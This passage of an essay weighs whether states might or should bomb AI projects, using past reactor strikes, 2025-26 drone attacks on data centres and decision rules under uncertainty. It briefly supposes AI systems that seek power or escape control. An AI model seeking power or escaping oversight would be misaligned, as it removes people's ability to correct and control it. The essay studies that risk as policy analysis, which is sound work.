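Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in a single raid in June 1981. French engineers were building the reactor openly, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, was inspecting the project. Experts still disagree about how useful the reactor would have been for making bombs. Iraq, which was fighting Iran, did not strike back at the time. But it greatly expanded a secret programme to enrich uranium, which eventually employed several thousand people. Inspectors uncovered the full programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when it had not yet produced a bomb. The raid closed off one route to a weapon but probably made Iraq try harder on another, so nobody can say with confidence whether it delayed an Iraqi bomb.

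The 2007 raid on Syria had a clearer result. Israeli aircraft destroyed a nearly finished reactor that North Korea had helped to build in Syria's eastern desert. Israeli intelligence had obtained photographs from inside the building, and American analysts agreed that it was a reactor. They had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, however, because they could find no plant for extracting plutonium. President Bush had declined to attack. Israel kept quiet about the raid, which let Syria's leaders pretend that nothing important had happened. They did not retaliate, and no sign has emerged that they built another reactor. Syria's project depended on one building and on foreign experts, so a single raid could end it.

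Iran's programme was much larger. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes*, inspectors had frequent access to the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and reported no diversion of uranium. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which Scientific American describes as enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed the programme's main sites.

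President Trump said the strikes had "totally obliterated" those sites. According to Michigan Public (2025), a preliminary Defense Intelligence Agency report suggested that they had delayed Iran's nuclear program by only months, though the Pentagon stressed that the report was low-confidence. Other American and Israeli assessments put the delay at anywhere from one or two years to "several", according to The Algemeiner's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Believes Iran’s Enriched Uranium Survived War With Israel* (2025). CSIS's *Damage to Iran’s Nuclear Program* found from satellite images that the strikes had destroyed key infrastructure but that Iran was already starting to rebuild. In GDN Online's *IAEA chief says Iran could be enriching uranium within months*, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said "You cannot disinvent this" and thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

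The attack also left inspectors knowing much less about Iran's nuclear program. Iran suspended cooperation with them, and in February 2026 it told the IAEA that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to CFJC Today's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. By then the agency could not enter any of Iran's four declared enrichment plants. It did not know the exact location of one of them, a new site at Isfahan, Israel National News reported. Much of the uranium was probably in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. The strikes had hit its entrance, but diplomats said the complex seemed largely unharmed, according to The Jerusalem Post.

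Iran retaliated in 2025 by firing missiles at Israel and an American base in Qatar. The United States and Israel attacked again at the end of February 2026, and a much longer war followed. Reuters (2026) reported that in June, after three months of war, the IAEA made no major changes to its assessment of Iran's nuclear programme. Because the agency still could not account for the uranium, its assessment does not prove that the new bombing achieved nothing, and outsiders can hardly tell whether Iran is now trying harder to build a bomb.

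Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. No state has launched a preventive strike on the core nuclear programme of an established nuclear power. In 1969, during the Soviet Union's border conflict with China, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union never attacked them. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both have large nuclear arsenals, so the historical record provides the least evidence about the case that matters most, a strike on AI facilities in one of those two countries.

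### Drones over data centres

Iran's retaliation in 2026 included drone attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, which hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes how the strikes cut power and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage. In September, Amazon concluded that it could not restore data that customers had kept only at two of the sites. By then, most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed.

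Russian forces had also been striking data centres in Ukraine, and in October Ukraine responded by striking those of Yandex, a Russian technology company often compared with Google. *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) notes that Ukraine had not previously made Russian data centres part of its air campaign. Between 8 and 11 October, drones hit three of the company's six sites and shut down two of them completely. *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that connections to Yandex's network fell to about 70 per cent of normal on the first day.

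The damage spread far beyond Yandex. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) lists failures at news sites, an airport's website and services that people with diabetes use to monitor their blood sugar. Some customers could not reach their money, and one complained of having none for food. People in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis. Within days Ukraine also hit a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building.

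Three weeks after the first strike, Yandex had restored the key functions of all its services, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported. By 10 November it had recovered 97.16 per cent of the data in its cloud business. The remaining 2.84 per cent was permanently lost because the strikes had wrecked the equipment and those customers had no backups on the platform, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026).

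Yandex trains its language models on three supercomputers, which makes them the important machines for the AI question. A week after the first strike, specialists thought smoke and soot had probably damaged all three. They expected cleaning to take months and replacing ruined chips to take years, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026). But on 26 October Yandex said all three were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places. It planned to use them for training again once they were back online, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026).

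Neither account is fully reliable, because the specialists were judging from a distance and Yandex had a strong incentive to play down its losses. The attack interrupted training for some weeks if Yandex is right, but may have set Russia back by years if the specialists are. An attacker who wanted to stop Russian AI would have faced the same uncertainty and might have felt obliged to strike again.

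These attacks show that cheap drones can reach large data centres and put them out of action. They are poor evidence that a strike could stop an advanced AI project, because the attackers were trying instead to disrupt services, punish an enemy or retaliate. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the Yandex strikes to have little effect on the worldwide AI race, since Russia may be three to five years behind the leaders.

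### What would survive a strike

A finished AI model is a long list of numbers called weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Iran could hide its enriched uranium but could not copy it, whereas an AI developer can keep copies of its best model in several cities. Those copies would survive a missile that destroyed the building where the model was trained. A strike would therefore do the most good before a dangerous model was finished. Even then, the developer would lose only the work done since it last saved a copy elsewhere.

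The next obstacle is spare capacity. Suppose a developer is using five equal data centres for a training run with three months left, and missiles destroy two of them. If the other three can take over the work, the rest of the run will take five months instead of three. The developer could shorten the delay by taking computers away from its consumer services. A government that thought its survival was at stake could order every company in the country to do the same.

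Better algorithms would also make up for lost computers. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cited, a country that lost two-thirds of its computers could train the same model just as fast a year later without replacing any. The estimate might not hold after an attack, because researchers need computers to test new algorithms. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect progress in distributed computing, which spreads one training run across many sites and would leave an attacker with no single building to target.

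The best reason to think the damage could last is that advanced chips can be hard to get. Yandex's supercomputers run on American-designed chips that Russia cannot easily replace, and a country that could neither buy nor make advanced chips might need years to recover from losing them. Large data centres are also slow and expensive to build. But the computers might be moved before an attack. Yandex says it moved its supercomputers within weeks, so the Council on Foreign Relations' point that data centres cannot move when threatened applies to the buildings but not necessarily to the computers inside. A much larger cluster would be harder to move, because the new site would need as much power and cooling as the old one.

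The researchers would usually survive too, with everything they had learned. Grossi's remark about Iran applies at least as well to AI, since researchers publish much of their work and take the rest with them when they change companies. Their government might respond as Iraq's did, by giving them more money and making their work more secret.

Finally, many data centres serve both AI developers and the public, as two of the Yandex sites did. Bombing such a site could cut off payments and medical services along with AI training, which affects whether the strike would be lawful and how the victim would respond. A developer could exploit this by training its most dangerous models in buildings that also store hospital records. An attacker could avoid much of the harm by hitting only sites built for AI, but it would have to know which sites those were, and progress in AI is hard to observe from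 outside.

A strike could achieve more than physical damage if it frightened the target's leaders into giving up. Syria's leaders apparently did, but Iraq hid its work and Iran shut out the inspectors. Iraq's and Iran's responses are worrying for anyone who hopes a strike would lead to an AI treaty, because such a treaty would need inspections.

### Why RAND thinks an attack unlikely

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper for RAND, examined whether the race to AGI might lead to such an attack. They considered three scenarios and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. Their reasoning starts from four things that a government would consider, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, sets out:

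- how the balance of power would change
- how well different ways of preventing the change would work
- what each of them would cost
- whether conflict with the rival looked inevitable anyway

War is unlikely because all four factors would have to favour it. Leaders would have to believe that AGI would leave them permanently at a rival's mercy, that force could prevent this, and that the fighting would not escalate into an equally ruinous war. If AI spread slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that had fallen behind would have time to catch up. If hacking could slow the rival, bombing would look needlessly dangerous. Even *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed MAIM, calls attacks on data centres with physical weapons "likely unnecessary".

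The judgment depends heavily on what leaders believe. Burdette and Demelash think the danger would be greatest if leaders expected AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expected the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. Leaders who believed this, and who thought they could avoid a general war, "might roll the iron dice". Rendall and colleagues point out that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which makes them careless about losing control of AI but also less likely to start a war over it. Warning leaders about superintelligence may therefore make them both more cautious about AI and more likely to go to war over it. The warnings and rapid progress of 2026 may already have made the 2025 judgment outdated.

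Analysts have no past case to draw on, and not all of them share RAND's view of the odds. Patell and Guest write that estimates of the likelihood of preventive conflict "vary dramatically", with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and a separate article by Burdette and others at the low end.

Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state from gaining one. A state that already had AGI would know what the technology was worth and might have new weapons to use. But it would not intend to shut down its own systems, so its attack would do little to reduce the risk of human extinction.

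Burdette and Demelash, like Mazarr, propose dispersing and protecting data centres to make attacks less rewarding. That would also make it harder to stop a project that really was about to escape control.

### The share of risk removed and the added chance of war

Whether a strike would save lives on average depends mostly on what share of the AI risk it would remove and how much it would add to the chance of nuclear war. Let p be the chance that AI causes extinction if nobody strikes, s the share of that risk the strike removes, q the added chance of nuclear war and W the number of people the war would kill. With eight billion people alive, the strike saves lives on average only if

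q × W < s × p × 8 billion.

Most of the evidence about past strikes concerns delay, and a delay removes some of the risk only if people use the time well, for example by making AI safer or agreeing on a treaty. Suppose a strike delays a project by a year and nobody uses the time well. If the project has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction, the strike gives eight billion people a 10 per cent chance of one more year of life, or 800 million years in all. A nuclear war that killed four billion people with forty years left to live would take 160 billion years of life from them. The strike is then worthwhile only if it adds less than half a percentage point to the chance of war, compared with 20 points for a strike that removed the danger completely.

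Longer delays would probably need repeated strikes. If each strike delayed AI development by a year and had a 5 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war, a ten-year delay would come with about a 40 per cent chance of war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says research is still needed on whether repeated sabotage would be viable and whether it would lead to escalation. It adds that past sabotage has mostly happened in wartime, so there is little experience of how a country at peace would respond.

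Nobody knows s even roughly. Past strikes on nuclear programmes achieved anything from a delay of perhaps a few months in Iran to what looks like a permanent end in Syria, and AI differs from both cases in ways that mostly favour the defender. The value of s could even be negative, if a strike drove the project into hiding or persuaded its leaders to skip safety tests so they could finish before the next strike.

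The best available clue to q comes from the 2024 survey of nuclear specialists. The median specialist thought that fighting between China and the United States would nearly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 2045, which would add almost five percentage points. But the question covered even fairly small clashes. A missile strike on a project that Chinese leaders considered vital might be much more dangerous, or less dangerous if both governments were determined to keep the fighting small.

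Ukraine's strikes on data centres in Russia are slightly reassuring, because Russia has nuclear weapons and did not use them in response. However, Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, the two countries had already been at war for more than four years, and Russia's survival did not depend on Yandex. Support for a strike on China will depend on estimates that no past case could disprove. Someone who thinks it would remove half the AI risk and add 1 per cent to the chance of nuclear war will favour it, while someone who thinks it would remove none of the AI risk and add 20 per cent to the chance of nuclear war will oppose it.

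## How to decide when the probabilities cannot be trusted

The standard way to choose between uncertain options is to compare expected losses, multiplying each possible loss by its probability. As before, p is the chance of extinction from AI, s the share of it a strike would remove and q the added chance of nuclear war. Let A be the loss from extinction and N the loss from the war, either of which may count more than deaths. Expected loss favours the strike if

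p × s × A > q × N.

Suppose AI has a probability p of causing human extinction, which would kill eight billion people. Suppose also that a strike would cut that probability by a fifth but add 10 percentage points to the chance of a nuclear war that kills two billion. On average, the strike would save 1.6 billion × p lives from extinction and lose 200 million to war, so it is worthwhile only if p is above 12.5 per cent. All these numbers are illustrative, and the break-even value of p depends heavily on them.

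| How much extinction counts | Strike adds 10 points to the chance of war | Strike adds 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Eight billion deaths | 12.5% | 1.25% |
| A hundred times more, because of future generations | 0.125% | 0.0125% |

Published estimates of AI risk range from about 0.1 per cent to 70 per cent, so people who accept the same formula can reach opposite conclusions.

The formula also leaves out some possible outcomes. A conventional war between great powers could kill millions. The AI that the strike destroyed might have cured diseases or given one country lasting power over the rest. The formula compares a strike with doing nothing, although a government would usually have milder options. It counts deaths a government causes the same as deaths it fails to prevent, which many moral theories do not. It also needs a single number for each probability, though perhaps nobody knows the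 probabilities that precisely.

### What a single probability hides

The roll of a die is random, and probability describes it well. Not knowing what is on the die's faces is a different kind of uncertainty, called ignorance. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that ignorance makes up most of the uncertainty about whether AI will cause human extinction, and that experts should report it separately.

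Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. A third of the faces you have seen have a star, so one in three is a reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling one. But you know only that at least one of the six faces has a star, so your belief in a star, in the technical sense, is one-sixth. Since two faces are blank, at most four can have a star, so the plausibility of a star is four-sixths. The gap between belief and plausibility comes entirely from the three faces you haven't seen. If you saw them, belief, plausibility and probability would all be the same number.

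Lohn writes a state of knowledge as three numbers that add up to one: the weight of evidence for an event, the weight against it, and the unknown part. For the die, they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the weight for the event, and plausibility is that weight plus the unknown part. To get a probability, Lohn divides the weight for the event by the combined weight for and against, ignoring the unknown part. Two experts with very different knowledge of AI could therefore give the same probability of extinction.

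| For, against, unknown | Probability | Belief | Plausibility | Verdict if the break-even is 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | Strike |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 25% | 0.1% | 99.7% | Undecided |

Both experts would tell a president "25 per cent", twice the break-even figure. But one of them knows almost nothing. If that expert found a little more reassuring evidence, raising the weight against extinction from 0.003 to 0.009, the probability would fall to 10 per cent, below break-even, and the case for a strike would disappear. The same evidence would hardly change the well-informed expert's answer.

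Ignorance may also explain some of the disagreement between experts. In the 2023 project that brought sceptics and worried people together, the sceptics began with an estimate of 0.1 per cent and the worried group with 25 per cent. Lohn shows that both groups could have had the same belief in catastrophe. The sceptics might have thought they had strong evidence against it, while the worried group thought hardly anyone knew anything. Nobody asked the groups how much they thought was known, so we can't tell whether this was the case.

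Combining experts' estimates is harder still. If two experts are 15 and 20 per cent certain of catastrophe, the remaining 85 and 80 per cent could be ignorance or evidence that no catastrophe will happen. Lohn explains the difference with a witness who is 80 per cent reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The 20 per cent chance that the witness is unreliable is not evidence that the colonel is innocent.

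If the remainder is ignorance in both cases and the experts are independent, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32 per cent, which favours the strike. If the remainder is evidence against catastrophe, the answer depends on how an analyst treats the experts' contradictions. Dempster's rule discards them and rescales what is left, which gives 4.2 per cent and rules out the strike. Yager's rule counts them as ignorance, which gives a belief of 3 per cent and a plausibility of 32 per cent, so the matter remains undecided.

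AI experts are seldom independent, since they read much the same papers. For such cases Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works rather like an average and would give about 17 per cent. Lohn concedes that having several methods with such different results is an important shortcoming, and that belief and plausibility, like probability, are attempts to quantify the unknowable. Belief and plausibility are also not always lower and upper limits on the probability, so comparing them with a break-even figure is only a rough test.

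In practice, Lohn advises policymakers to keep asking how likely a catastrophe is, and also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against it. Lohn thinks the answers may produce alarmingly high plausibility figures that prompt more aggressive policies. It would be a mistake to strike an AI project because of such figures without asking the same questions about escalation. Nobody has much evidence on how a nuclear power would respond to the bombing of its most important AI project, so it is also highly plausible that the strike would start a nuclear war.

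### Choosing by the worst outcome

A government that distrusted every probability could ignore them all and choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, a rule philosophers call maximin. If a strike would certainly end the danger from AI, and a nuclear war would leave survivors, maximin favours the strike. This holds even if the chance of extinction from AI is one in a trillion and the war is certain, which is hard to accept. In the example, however, the strike removes only a fifth of the AI risk. Extinction is the worst outcome whether or not the government strikes, so maximin favours neither choice.

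*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) lists several other cautious rules, including minimax regret. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best alternative would have, and the rule picks the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. If a government held back, its greatest regret would be eight billion lives, in the case where a strike would have prevented extinction without causing a war. If it struck, its greatest regret would be two billion lives, in the case where the strike was unnecessary and caused a war. The rule therefore favours the strike, again whatever the probabilities are. But if a nuclear war might kill everyone, the greatest possible regret is eight billion lives for both choices, and this rule can't decide either.

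In *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2004) accepts maximin only under three conditions taken from John Rawls: the people deciding have good reason to doubt the probabilities, care little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and face outcomes they cannot accept. He uses these conditions to define a core version of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm before science has settled the causes. Hopster adds that the harm must be a realistic possibility, and scholars of the principle seem to agree.

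Gardiner thinks that climate change meets the three conditions. Some of the possible outcomes are catastrophic, and nobody knows the probability of abrupt change. Many people also accept that stabilising emissions would cost only about 2 per cent of world production, which is small compared with a possible catastrophe.

The AI case clearly meets Gardiner's condition about doubtful probabilities, and extinction is also an outcome nobody could accept. But while precaution against climate change would cost 2 per cent of world production, bombing a nuclear-armed rival risks another catastrophe, with a probability that is just as doubtful. Gardiner's conditions could therefore be cited both for and against a strike. Precaution works for climate change because the precaution is safe, but it gives no guidance when both choices may end in catastrophe.

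In a related criticism, Clarke (2009) argues in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle* that Gardiner's version avoids the paradox of forbidding every option only by applying to far fewer cases than most advocates of precaution want. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further, denying that any single rule captures what careful people do and pointing instead to a variety of practices in navigation. Gardiner's conditions do help with milder measures against AI risk, such as inspections, which cost something but are unlikely to start a nuclear war.

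Governments have already used precaution to justify a war. *Precaution Against Terrorism* (Stern and Wiener, 2006) describes the American security strategy of September 2002 as the precautionary principle applied to terrorism. The strategy called for attacks on potential enemies before a threat was imminent, and required "rogue" states to show that they had no weapons of mass destruction. According to an essay in the London Review of Books (2004), Tony Blair used the same reasoning to defend the Iraq war, putting the burden of proof on people who played down the danger. The invading forces found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction.

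Stern and Wiener conclude that any action against one risk creates others, and that a government should assess them all together. They point out that American officials had a procedure for reviewing precautionary rules on health and the environment, but none for precautionary measures in national security. A government considering a strike on an AI project would need such a review even more, because it could not repair a mistake that led to nuclear war.

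In *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle*, Quiggin thinks that ignorance can give a reason to prefer one choice even when it affects both. People tend to overestimate their own capabilities, so Quiggin favours a general rule against preventive war over judging each war by its expected results. American officials misjudged how close the Soviet Union and China were to a bomb, which gives this some support. But people who build AI may also overestimate their capabilities, including their ability to control it, so Quiggin's point also gives a government reason to be cautious with its own AI projects, which it can slow down without attacking another country.

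### Giving bad outcomes more weight

Another way to be cautious is to give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the rest. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, prefers this to the precautionary principle. Critics say that principle considers only one kind of worst case and neglects the harm precautions can do.

Buchak gives the example of a student choosing between music and law. Success as a musician would be worth 10 but has a 10 per cent chance, while success as a lawyer would be worth 1 and has a 99 per cent chance. Failure is worth nothing. The expected values are almost equal, at 1 for music and 0.99 for law. A cautious student might square each chance of success, which shrinks small chances much more than large ones. Music is then worth 0.1 and law 0.98. Neither following expected value nor being more cautious is irrational, and the difference matters most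 for choices that people make only once. A government often has to decide for people whose attitudes to risk it doesn't know. Buchak argues that it should then be as cautious as a reasonable person could be.

This barely changes the example, although it seems to suit a decision about extinction. Squaring roughly doubles the weight of any unlikely disaster, including both extinction and nuclear war, so the break-even chance of extinction falls only from 12.5 to about 12 per cent. Greater caution does not help a government choose between two catastrophes unless one choice is clearly safer.

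### Ranges of probability and milder options

Officials who can't agree on a number may still agree on a range. In the example, the strike breaks even when p is 1.25 times q, the amount it adds to the chance of war. If q could be anywhere from 1 to 10 percentage points, the strike is worthwhile for every value of q when p is above 12.5 per cent, and for none when p is below 1.25 per cent. Between those figures, the answer depends on where in the range q falls.

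But the share of risk the strike would remove is uncertain too. If the developer may have copies of its model elsewhere, that share could be zero, and no value of p would justify the strike across the whole range of estimates. A government that required every reasonable assumption to favour a strike would probably never strike.

A less demanding rule, which Stewart lists as Γ-maximin, picks the option whose worst expected loss across the range is smallest. If p might be as high as 30 per cent and q as high as 20 per cent, the worst expected loss from leaving the project alone is 2.4 billion lives. The figure for the strike is 2.32 billion, because it leaves four-fifths of the AI risk in place and adds the risk of war. The rule therefore narrowly favours the strike. But if q might be as high as 25 per cent, the strike's figure rises to 2.42 billion and the rule favours leaving the project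 alone. The decision then depends on who can get the most alarming estimate included in the range, which is a poor way to decide whether to go to war.

Looking for options that do tolerably well under many assumptions is more useful. *The precautionary principle*, a paper on public decision-making, treats precaution mainly as advice on how to set up a decision, by comparing each act with the feasible alternatives. Suppose inspections and limits on chip sales would cut the AI risk by a tenth but raise the chance of nuclear war by 0.1 percentage points. The table gives the average number of deaths, in millions, for different chances of extinction.

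| Option | p = 0.1% | p = 5% | p = 20% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the project alone | 8 | 400 | 1,600 | 4,000 |
| Inspections and chip limits | 9 | 362 | 1,442 | 3,602 |
| Strike | 206 | 520 | 1,480 | 3,400 |

The milder measures are the best option, or within about a million deaths of it, in every column but the last. They also make the strike harder to justify. The strike is better than doing nothing when p is above 12.5 per cent, but better than the milder measures only when p is above about 25 per cent, because they remove half as much risk as the strike and add a hundredth of the danger.

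On these numbers, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50 per cent is still right to prefer the strike. The milder measures might also fail, because they require the rival's cooperation or at least control over its chip supply. If they failed, a government would have to compare the strike with doing nothing after all.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

The worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, says that commentators who dismiss the risk of human extinction from AI forget this principle. NASA's managers put the risk of a catastrophic space shuttle failure at 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. *Challenger* exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its seals could fail in the cold. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident for every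 ten million flights, and Price suggests that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could kill everyone.

Price's principle puts the burden of proof on people who want to set the danger aside, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. These positions are compatible because Price is discussing which risks deserve attention, and Narayanan and Kapoor are discussing which policies a state may impose. A 1 per cent chance of extinction is more than enough to justify a research programme, but it doesn't necessarily justify a missile attack. A strike that added 10 percentage points to the chance of nuclear war would itself exceed Price's limit by a factor of about a million.

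A story about a large enough loss could justify anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and threatens a harm so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify handing over the money. The break-even formula has the same problem. If extinction counts a million times more because of future generations, then under the formula the strike is worthwhile whenever the chance of extinction is above one in eight million. Price thinks the objection is reasonable in general but irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities that experts give are far from tiny.

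That reply depends on the probabilities being reliable. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* criticises what it calls the "nontrivial probability gambit". Someone challenges a claim about very high stakes, and its defender, without giving any new evidence, answers that even a 1 per cent chance of its being true would be enough. The blog argues that strong and initially implausible claims need extensive argument before anyone gives them such a probability.

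A probability of 1 per cent can sound modest and still be much too high. Titotal imagines asking a friend how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a giant eruption in the next fifty years. The friend knows nothing about volcanoes, thinks it would be arrogant to go as low as 1 per cent, and so answers 5 per cent. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes the friend's answer about 700 times too high.

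People can sometimes justify a very low probability without statistics. Titotal discusses the worry that someone might use asteroid-deflection technology to aim an asteroid at the Earth. Hardly anyone wants to kill billions of people, the plan would need dozens or hundreds of people to cooperate, and hitting a planet is harder than missing it. These are good reasons to put the risk below 1 in 10,000. But with AI, people disagree about the reasons themselves, including whether advanced systems would seek power, so it is hard to say whether an expert who gives 5 per cent is making the friend's mistake.

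Giving future generations great weight also raises the stakes of a strike, because survivors of a nuclear war might never rebuild, and that would destroy the future too. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of this after a war. If extinction counts as a hundred times worse than eight billion deaths, the break-even chance of AI extinction is then about 0.62 per cent instead of 0.125 per cent. Giving the future even more weight lowers the figure towards 0.5 per cent but never below it, because the future is at stake in both choices.

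The lower limit depends on how likely the survivors are to recover. If the chance that they never recover is 1 in 10,000, the limit is only 0.005 per cent. This chance is among the least certain quantities in the study of nuclear war, so appealing to future generations makes the decision depend more on guesswork.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculation can produce a tiny probability and still contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the chance of disaster only on the assumption that its argument is sound. The true chance has two parts:

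(chance if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is flawed. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

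Serious errors are more common than that. One analysis of medical papers suggested that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield four to eight megatons. It yielded fifteen because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

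Ord and colleagues applied the idea to particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. A calculation behind the safety report for an American collider put one of the dangers below two in a billion per year, but the calculation took about thirty steps. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3 per cent. The collider had run for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in the argument. It relied on the Earth having survived natural collisions, although nobody would be here to notice if it hadn't. The risk was still minute after correcting for this.

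Some nuclear estimates need the same correction. The 2024 estimate, which put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at about six in a trillion per year, would rise to about one in a million with the error rates in the example. A confident military plan is an even better example. Suppose planners say that a strike has only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of starting a nuclear war. If there is a 5 per cent chance that they have misjudged the rival, and a 20 per cent chance of war if they have, the chance of nuclear war is actually about 1 per cent. The strike is then worthwhile only if the chance of extinction is above about 1.26 per cent, compared with 0.0125 per cent using the planners' figure.

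Very high estimates come down for the same reason. Yudkowsky gave a columnist a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI. If the argument behind that estimate has an even chance of being flawed, and the chance of extinction is 5 per cent if it is flawed, the estimate falls to about 52 per cent. That still favours the strike in the example. The possibility of error could move a middling estimate, such as 5 per cent, either way, so it is no reason to strike or to hold back.

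Some critics worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two chances cancel out. But people can describe how an AI catastrophe or a nuclear war might happen, and there is no reason to expect the chances to cancel in those cases.

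Independent arguments can reduce the danger of error. A later safety study of Europe's Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes would decay. It also argued that black holes which didn't decay would be dangerous only if they could quickly shed their electric charge, which they probably couldn't, and that stable black holes able to swallow the Earth quickly would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments would have to fail for the black holes to be dangerous. Ord and colleagues also recommend that one team assess a risk while another looks for flaws in its work. A government could do the same with the intelligence behind a strike. But the case for a strike usually requires several claims to be true at once. The rival must be close to superintelligence, the system must be deadly, and the missiles must stop it for good, so checking one claim doesn't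 make up for a weakness in another.

### Nuclear explosives and asteroids

*Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* (Baum, 2019) compares two catastrophes in this way. A nuclear explosion might push an asteroid off a collision course with Earth, but keeping nuclear explosives for that purpose could make nuclear war more likely. Baum tried to determine whether such a programme would raise or lower the total risk.

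Baum first asked what nuclear explosives would add to other ways of deflecting asteroids. If governments also developed non-nuclear methods, they might need the explosives only for the largest and most imminent collisions, which are very rare. The benefit of the nuclear programme is therefore much smaller than the whole risk from asteroids.

The effect on war was harder to judge. Nuclear weapons make major wars more destructive, but they may also make them less frequent by deterring attacks. A programme that gave countries a reason to keep their weapons could therefore increase the danger or reduce it. Baum reached no firm conclusion about the total risk, but in a summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) leaned, with low confidence, towards thinking that the programme would increase it. Four years earlier, in *Should Nuclear Devices Be Used to Stop Asteroids?*, Baum had thought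 that a stockpile reserved for asteroids deserved serious consideration and, at least at first glance, should not interfere with disarmament.

Asteroids are perhaps the best measured global catastrophic risk, yet a careful analyst still could not say whether using nuclear weapons against them was worth the dangers, because it was hard to predict how governments would behave. This problem is worse for a strike on an AI project, which would attack a nuclear power directly rather than give governments another reason to keep weapons they already have. Nobody can measure the chance of human extinction from AI the way astronomers measure an asteroid's path, either.

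The institute lists advanced AI as another trade-off of this kind, since it could reduce some catastrophic risks while creating new ones. Baum's method applies to AI even though the asteroid numbers do not. Before weighing a strike against the risk of nuclear war, a government would have to work out how much of the AI risk it could remove by safer means, because only the remaining risk would count in favour of the strike.

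## Whether a strike could be lawful or just

A strike on an AI project might save lives on average and still be illegal or wrong. Separate bodies of law cover the decision to use force and the choice of targets, so a strike could comply with one and violate the other.

### The ban on force and the right of self-defence

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter (1945) forbids "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or independence. Firing missiles at a data centre would plainly be a use of force. A cyberattack that wrecked the computers probably would be too, but secretly corrupting a training run might not be. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that threatening force is unlawful if using it would be. This is a problem for deterrence, because if a strike would be illegal, so would the public warning that Yudkowsky wants governments to give.

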